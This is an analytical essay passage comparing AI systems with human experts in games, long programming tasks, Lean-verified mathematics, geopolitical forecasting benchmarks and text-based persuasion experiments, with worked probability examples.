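With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here because machines usually need far more trial and error. The result somewhat weakens the idea that learning from little experience is a human speciality, but Astra had been through an enormous amount of training before it saw the first game. Astra beat the typical person who completed each level, but ARC Prize did not compare it with the best players, so the test does not show that it is superhuman in the sense used here.

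In a separate trial, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would move, and checked their predictions against what happened. The people in ARC Prize's study had no such tools, so the comparison with them isn't fair. But the trial is directly relevant to the objection that skill at search doesn't carry over, because Astra worked out the rules of an unfamiliar problem and then built a search program to solve it. Human programmers did that job for Deep Blue.

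ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Unlike most real-life problems, ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

### Long tasks and compounding errors

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task AI models can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and give the same tasks to each model. They then fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. This horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

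The hours measure how long the tasks take people, and the model may need much less time. A 50% horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that the model is as good as a professional, because a professional who failed half of all two-day jobs would soon lose customers.

When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% time horizon at only 27 minutes.

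This is partly because errors compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of success is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the chance of success at each step is 99%, the chance of completing the whole task falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69. The 80% horizon would then be roughly a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth, so compounding errors cannot be the whole explanation.

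Tasks of the same length also differ in kind, and a model may fail some kinds however short they are. Suppose a model always fails 15% of tasks for this reason and gets each step of the rest right 99% of the time. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it has to complete 94% of the rest, which it can do only for tasks of up to 6 steps. To succeed on 50% of all tasks, it has to complete 59% of the rest, which it can do for tasks of up to about 53 steps. The 50% horizon is then nearly nine times as long as the 80% one.

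Exact search programs hardly suffer from this problem. A 2 GHz processor that got one step in a billion wrong would make about two errors every second, too many for a computation as long as the proof of the 85,900-point tour. Such proofs are possible only because processors make errors far more rarely and a separate program can check the result.

Checking helps AI models in the same way. Suppose a test catches 90% of a model's errors, and the model repeats a step whenever the test finds one. Undetected errors then fall from about one step in 100 to about one in 1,000, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. Testing only the final answer can help as much. If a model succeeds 37% of the time, five independent attempts will include at least one success about 90% of the time, but without a reliable test the user has no good way to tell which answer is right.

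Retrying is less useful when errors are not independent, because a model's misinterpretation of a task may recur on the next attempt. People also make slips and repeat mistakes, and they rely on checklists and colleagues to catch them. A machine's advantage on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether a quick and exact test exists, and mathematics has the best such test.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

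Mathematicians can write a proof in *Lean*, a programming language designed to let a computer check every step. A small program called the *kernel* does the checking by fixed rules of logic, so it can catch the mistakes that statistical AI models make. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. A model can therefore propose thousands of bad arguments without harm. But Lean cannot check whether the statement in the file is the problem that mathematicians meant, so a person has to confirm that.

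Even with Lean, a list of solved problems can give a misleading picture of what AI can do. Terence Tao, who advised on AlphaEvolve, complained in a 2026 lecture that companies announce their successes and not their failures, and often don't disclose what an attempt cost or how much mathematicians helped. To avoid most of these problems, Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test for the research organisation Epoch AI and describe it in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

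The test uses questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, had criticised people for using the whole list to measure progress. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and small changes to known methods were enough to solve them. For the test, he chose the 68 he thought most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. A person's solution to any one of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

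Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access or human help, and it must produce a Lean proof or disproof of the statement.

Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. This raised the total solved to five and cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Astra solved two of the five in every attempt and the other three in only some attempts. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would have about an 80% chance of solving it within four attempts, so most of the remaining problems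 were probably beyond its ability under those conditions.

No person had solved any of these problems, so Astra went further than the best mathematicians had on the ones it solved. Its score of 3% is low, but that does not show that people are ahead. No mathematicians took the same test, and a person given 72 hours to solve one of Erdős's hardest open questions would almost certainly fail.

The need for a Lean proof may also make the models look weaker than they are. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. The written proof is 18 pages long, while the Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many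 through a single release of proofs from OpenAI.

Expert referees can judge proofs that nobody has translated into Lean. For the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had already solved but not published. Adamczewski and Bloom describe its second round, in which thirty referees assessed 39 submissions from four AI systems in a double-blind review. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. On those seven, at least one AI system roughly matched the mathematicians who had set the problem, and on the other three none did.

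### Verified, reviewed or only claimed

The most famous results of 2026 came from inside AI companies, and some have much better support than others.

| Result | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed, according to the Navier–Stokes equations | 8 September | Verified in Lean, but the written paper does not match |
| 722 manuscripts on hundreds of problems | 6 October | Many verified in Lean, the rest claimed |
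| The Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in a small space, holds in any number of dimensions | 26 October | Claimed, with the proof public |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumed limit on methods for solving logic puzzles, is false | 26 October | Claimed, with the proof public |
| Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, is mathematically sound | 26 October | Claimed, with the proof withheld |
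| The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are spread out, is true | 20 November | Verified in Lean, with the statement confirmed by outsiders |
| A fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force | 20 November | Claimed, with some of the data missing |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether they allow a smooth flow to break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had found a proof that they do. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the system used about 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that can act on their own. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its statement of the problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid. The institute said the question had "apparently been settled" but promised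 an unhurried review. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper published with it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore looks secure, but mathematicians can't rely on the paper to explain the proof that Lean checked.

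In October, OpenAI published 372 groups of results from a model it had given about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group contained the solution to one problem, the model's success rate would be about 9%. The real rate could be higher or lower, because some groups may cover several problems and others only report progress on one. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, so people can't have guided the model through each proof.

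The claim about the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters for the limits on every solver, human or machine. The hypothesis is that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. If it is false, some problems are easier than specialists had assumed. That would not show that P equals NP, because the time could grow more slowly than exponentially but still faster than any fixed power of the puzzle's size.

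Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Andreas Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that a few of the longest checks were still running on 22 November, but none had rejected it.

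This is the strongest single piece of evidence in mathematics that AI can help to solve a problem that had defeated the best people, but it isn't evidence about a machine working alone. In Alpöge's account in the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument, and Maier writes that nobody can explain the whole proof. Mathematicians had the same difficulty, on a smaller scale, with the computer proof about colouring Pythagorean triples.

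GeekWeek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* reports that two researchers released a traditional 940-page proof of the hypothesis at about the same time, after 12 years of work. If their proof is correct, people could prove the hypothesis themselves, and Claude's main advantage was speed. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

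Speed is also the main advantage in translating known proofs into Lean. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job expected to take years. Mathematicians have accepted the theorem since the 1990s, so Claude did not solve anything new.

### Research without a proof checker

Success in mathematics may be weak evidence of ability in other kinds of research. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises Astra's results but gives two reasons why mathematics suits AI. Answers are definitely right or wrong, and a company can generate endless practice problems. Cancer research and military strategy offer neither advantage. Moravec's landscape also suggests caution, since he placed theorem-proving in the foothills.

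Kelly adds that many experiments take a fixed amount of time. Nobody can speed up the metabolism of a living cell, so a study of cells may last months or years however clever the scientist is. He accepts that simulations can pick out the most promising experiments, so machines may still save researchers a lot of time.

Scientific work is also harder to judge than a mathematical proof. Lean accepts any valid proof, even if it is inelegant or unimportant. Scientists also have to choose sensible experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, and no program can check either the way Lean checks a proof.

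## Trials in forecasting and persuasion, where better thinking may gain less

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect smaller gains outside games and mathematics for another reason. They think human limitations rarely matter enough in real tasks for machines to pull far ahead, as they have in chess.

### Why most tasks may be unlike chess

In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which draws on a 2025 essay he wrote with Kapoor, Narayanan separates three kinds of limit on what people can do. In chess, the limit is computation, because a player cannot examine enough lines of play. In writing, the limit is intrinsic to the task, because more thought will hardly improve a letter that is already clear and complete. In medical research, the limit is missing knowledge, because nobody can work out by thought alone whether an untested drug is safe. A faster machine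 easily overcomes the computational limit, but speed alone does little about the other two.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the prediction they drew from this argument, that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest", a much narrower task than persuasion in general.

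The original essay explains the prediction by *irreducible error*, the error that remains because chance plays a part in the events themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think human forecasters are already close to that limit. Scott Alexander replies that evolution on the African savannah did not select people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they reached the best possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that by human ability they mean what trained people can do with their tools, not a biological limit, and they accept that better polls or training can reduce the error. They argue that forecasting needs fairly little calculation, so a good team with simple tools can already get nearly everything out of the available data.

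That answers the point about evolution, but only measurement can settle how much room for improvement remains. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical essay, cites protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stuck at about 40% until AlphaFold reached about 90%. People had been near a human limit but far from the limit of what is possible. The example shows that a long plateau is poor evidence of a ceiling. The example is weaker evidence about elections, because proteins obey fixed physical laws and AlphaFold could learn from a large record of solved cases.

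### The smallest error a forecaster can make

Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the forecast probability, and square the difference. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a perfect forecaster says 70%. The score is 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no forecaster can expect to do better.

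| Forecast | Average Brier score | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The avoidable part of a forecast's error is the square of the distance between the forecast and the true chance. A forecaster who goes from 20 percentage points off to 10 therefore removes three-quarters of the avoidable error, leaving only 0.01 to gain.

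Such small differences are hard to detect. On a single event like this one, the forecaster who says 80% beats the perfect forecaster 70% of the time. The perfect forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after more than 300 independent questions of this kind.

Headroom in forecasting is how far the best human score is above the irreducible error. Nobody knows how large that error is, because we see only whether an event happened, not how likely it was. A score of 0.08 could therefore be the best possible on one set of questions and mediocre on another.

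Alexander tried to estimate the room for improvement anyway in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026), a reply to Daniel Reeves. Reeves had co-written a 2010 study of *prediction markets*, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sport and 6% on film takings, which could mean there was little more to predict. Alexander points out that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep matches uncertain. The sports markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, beat it by 0.13.

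He then used a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. On his rough figures, the best AI forecasters were at 30, Metaculus's professionals at 35, and the best human team at 40 to 50. He guessed that the best possible AI might score between 56 and 85. When a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens, an AI at those levels would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. If half of all events that the market puts at 50% happen, and the AI's probabilities are accurate on average, the AI's Brier score on them would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market.

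The top estimate assumes that human forecasters are as far from the limit as human chess players are, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. The lower estimates assume that AI will bring gains about as large as earlier improvements in forecasting did. Alexander says the numbers are approximate, and he puts the chance that AI will end up far ahead of top forecasters at about 70%.

### Models against superforecasters

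*Superforecasters* are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters therefore perform well below what people can achieve.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that compares human forecasters with AI. Software generates its 1,000 questions about the future and regularly replaces them, so no model can have seen the answers in training. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *Dataset questions* ask how figures will change in sources such as economic databases, stock market data and records of armed conflict.

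Expert forecasters at first beat every model on a forecasting test. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a later update from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model in the sample and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to catch up in late 2026.

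They seem to have done so slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time, though the result doesn't rule out a small real difference in either direction. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before.

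The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people whose performance is held fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same problem as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term questions and dataset questions. Both kinds probably favour machines, which can look up long series of past figures faster than people can.

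A different problem with market questions is that entrants receive the current market price and can copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone had done better than the price. By 11 August the test had scored 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since it suggests that good forecasters, both human and machine, were approaching a limit on these questions. But a market price already combines the judgement of many people, and probably of some machines, so it is hard to beat, and failing to beat it does not prove where the limit lies.

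### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus runs forecasting contests between people and machines on new questions. Its professionals beat the machines in all four quarterly contests from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Their lead was larger at the end than at the beginning, and it could plausibly have been due to chance only in the last quarter of 2024. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

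An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also took second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants, while people took third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction. According to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, scores depended on how far each forecast was from the correct answer.

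Unlike ForecastBench, the Cup has live human competitors, but they entered by choice and shared a prize of only $5,000, so it doesn't test AI against the best people making their best effort. The rankings also vary between seasons. The AI company Preseen came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who has worked with Preseen compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches, though he now thinks AI is close to human performance.

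He attributes its success mostly to speed, since an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He thinks the system's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that people often rely on judgement because they have no time for a full analysis. If he is right, forecasting is more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, because human forecasters are limited partly by their speed.

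Betting profits could be better evidence, since a forecaster who beats the market has found something other bettors missed. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which is roughly 16 doublings. If a million people each staked everything on 16 fair coin tosses, about 15 would do as well by luck. Nobody bets quite like that, and the developer may well have had a real advantage, but one of the largest wins on a popular site is a poor guide to how much AI helps.

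According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by November 2026 specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat top people on ordinary questions, and general-purpose models were about six months behind. AI was weaker on *conditional* questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The experts Scott Alexander spoke to thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, whose answers policymakers may need more than simple predictions.

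### Debate champions and canvassers

Persuasion has no correct answer, but researchers can measure how far people change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

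| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row gives AI's lead within the coaching experiment, while the other rows come from an analysis that pools all three experiments.

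The human side had advantages. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by only one point, which could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's ability separately and found no good evidence that any of them was better than the AI.

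The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. A debater's average reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37, and across all the groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. Because the researchers limited length and speed at the same time, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

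These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters in chess but not in persuasion. They also suggest that the AI was no better than a good debater at choosing what to say in 50 words. Its arguments were not necessarily sounder, since participants were poor at noticing false claims and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

The fourth experiment measured persuasion by donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

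The effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

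The conditions suited AI in some ways. Everyone communicated by text with a stranger, while canvassers often talk to people face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, but this also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in arguments they had drafted in advance. They also could not start typing until the other person had replied. A friend, a doctor or an experienced negotiator might have done better.

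### Does the prediction hold?

The prediction about forecasting covers geopolitical events, but ForecastBench and the Cup also test other questions, including share prices and oil prices, which suit a machine with plenty of data. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe geopolitics as poorly suited to algorithms, because much of the evidence is hard to put into numbers and comparable past cases are often hard to identify. AI may therefore have reached parity on the full mix of questions while remaining behind on the geopolitical ones.

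It also matters whether people work in teams. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained that comparing one model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters was unfair, because a median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. That makes it more impressive that the machines matched the median. But a median doesn't show what a team can do when its members share evidence and correct one another, and Alexander's rough scale put the best such team 10 to 20 points above the best AI in August. The persuasion experiments involved no teams. Five people sharing the typing might have made up some of the AI's advantage in speed.

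The two sides also disagree about which tools people may use. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, and a post on Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, points out that people facing a capable AI can use AI themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that if people get credit for everything their AI does, the claim that AI cannot surpass them becomes true by definition. That is a fair objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's wider position, but their prediction mentions only *simple* automated tools, which would include a spreadsheet and a search engine but not Cassi's system. If a team did consult Cassi's system, its human members would help only if they knew when to overrule the program, as in chess.

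Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how large a lead would be meaningful. The superforecasters' earlier lead of 0.02 Brier points is a reasonable standard, since people on both sides treated it as a real difference. No result so far shows AI ahead by that much, so the forecasting prediction has held, although people are now level with AI rather than ahead of it.

The persuasion results are clearer. A lead of 4 to 8 points is large compared with an ordinary person's total effect of 4.7 points, although the 1.5 points that remained months later may matter much less. These experiments would refute a prediction about persuasion in general, for text conversations between strangers. But agreeing with a policy is not an action, and someone who gives 20 pence to a children's charity may want to do so. The prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it remains untested, because no experiment tried to persuade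 people to act clearly against their interests, for example by handing over their savings.

### What thinking cannot supply

Kelly's point about slow experiments applies to medicine, where the missing knowledge often has to come from trials. Suppose an existing drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. A trial needs nearly 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the benefit takes five years to appear, the trial will last at least five years.

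Choosing better candidates can still save a lot of time. Suppose each drug trial takes five years and researchers test candidates one after another. If one candidate in ten works, they will need 50 years on average to find a good one. Researchers whose candidates work one time in three will need 15. Even those who choose a working drug first will need five years, unless someone finds an earlier sign that the drug is working.

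People lack some information only because they haven't had time to read it. The Ethiopian election results were public, and the forecasting company Mantic feeds its system specialist datasets that general-purpose models cannot easily get. A faster reader knows more in such cases. But if a president has told nobody whether she will resign, there may be no document to find, and if she hasn't decided yet, she doesn't know either.

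Other people's choices can make an outcome uncertain however much a forecaster reads. Suppose the decided voters in an election split evenly between two candidates and another 10,000 voters choose at random. Each candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and the best Brier score a forecaster can expect is 0.25. If one candidate instead leads by 200 votes among the decided voters, they win about 98% of the time, and the best expected score is about 0.02. A forecaster could learn from a good poll which case applies. Real voters don't choose at random, and someone who understood them better might predict more of their choices, but nobody knows how many more. Voters may also react to a published forecast, for example by staying at home if their candidate seems certain to win.

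Persuasion also depends on people being willing to listen. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of AI's role in the 2024 elections, argues that campaigns struggle to reach the people they want to influence, and that social and personal circumstances affect votes more than AI-generated content does. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants. If 1% of voters accepted a similar conversation and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.13 points. Doubling either the AI's persuasive effect or the share of voters it reached would raise that to about 0.26 points.
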